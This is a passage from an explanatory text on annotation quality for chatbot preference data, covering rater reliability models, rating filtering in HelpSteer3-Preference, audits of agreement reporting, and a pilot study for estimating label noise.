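Rater-specific models estimate how reliable each rater is. Khetan and colleagues do this even with one label per example, by comparing each rater's labels with the model's predictions and giving less weight to raters who often disagree with the model. The method needs rater IDs and many labels per rater. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that few preference datasets have both several ratings per item and a record of who gave each one. The method will also discount a rater who is right about a harm that everyone else misses.

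Filtering is the crudest remedy, and it makes agreement figures hard to interpret. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025, *HelpSteer3-Preference*) collected three to five ratings per pair, on a scale from −3 to 3, for a dataset of 40,476 preference pairs. They kept the three ratings that agreed most and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. Ratings of 3, 2, 2, −1 and −3 would become 3, 2 and 2. The reported weighted kappa of 0.89 covers only the ratings left after filtering, so it is a poor measure of how well the original raters agreed. It also doesn't measure agreement about harm, because the team had removed unsafe prompts and responses.

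Another risk of filtering raters is that some of the people removed will simply hold a minority view. Ghafouri and colleagues changed many majority harm labels by removing raters, but did not show that the new labels were better.

Wang and colleagues also asked raters to justify each choice in a sentence or two. This may encourage care, but it is a weak check on the label. Wu asked 50 people to explain their choices after secretly swapping in the response they had rejected. They noticed only 9 per cent of the 200 swaps, and many wrote reasons that fitted the rejected response.

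### How often papers report agreement

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers gave no agreement statistic for 58 per cent of tasks in 2022–2025, down from 66 per cent in 2018–2021. Those shares include tasks where agreement doesn't apply, such as writing text or using a single rater. Papers gave the number of raters per item for 63 per cent of the recent tasks, slightly less often than in the earlier period. Only 11 of 1,901 recent tasks used soft labels. Papers that collected labels to build a dataset reported more detail than papers that used people to evaluate a model.

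The audit covers many kinds of labelling besides training data for chatbots. *Garbage In, Garbage Out?* (2019), a review of machine-learning papers in social computing, found that just under half of the papers that collected new labels did not say whether several people had labelled each item. Of the papers that did use several labellers per item, 70 per cent reported inter-rater agreement. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that technical reports on chatbots often give only partial reasons, or none, for how developers choose raters, check their work and combine their answers.

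### A test before buying the full dataset

A developer can find out whether labels are good enough with a pilot and a few training runs.

1. **Run a pilot G study.** Have ten or more people from the intended pool label the same 200 items, and repeat about 20 items per person on another day.
2. **Estimate the noise.** For two-way choices, convert the agreement rate into the value of a label. If raters agree 65 per cent of the time, a label is worth about 0.3 of a perfect one, so 50,000 single labels do the work of about 15,000. Then check whether even splits are more common than equal difficulty would predict.
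3. **Look for consistent differences.** Compare raters' flagging rates or preferences within each topic, and for features such as length, refusals and disclaimers. Include items with known answers to catch mistakes that raters share.
4. **Train on part of the data.** Fit the model to a quarter, half and all of the labels available, and test each version on items with several raters. Do the same after reversing a further 10 per cent of labels at random, which should cost about as much as losing a third of them.

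If accuracy is still rising with more data, the noise is tolerable and the next ratings should go to new examples, unless the projected number of ratings needed exceeds the budget. In that case, the labels are too noisy. If accuracy has levelled off below what the developer needs, and reversing more labels hardly changes it, random noise is probably not the obstacle. The developer should then look at the topics where raters differ consistently or fail the known-answer items. If most raters get a topic wrong, more labels from the same pool will teach the model their mistake, so that topic needs a clearer rubric, better sources or different raters.
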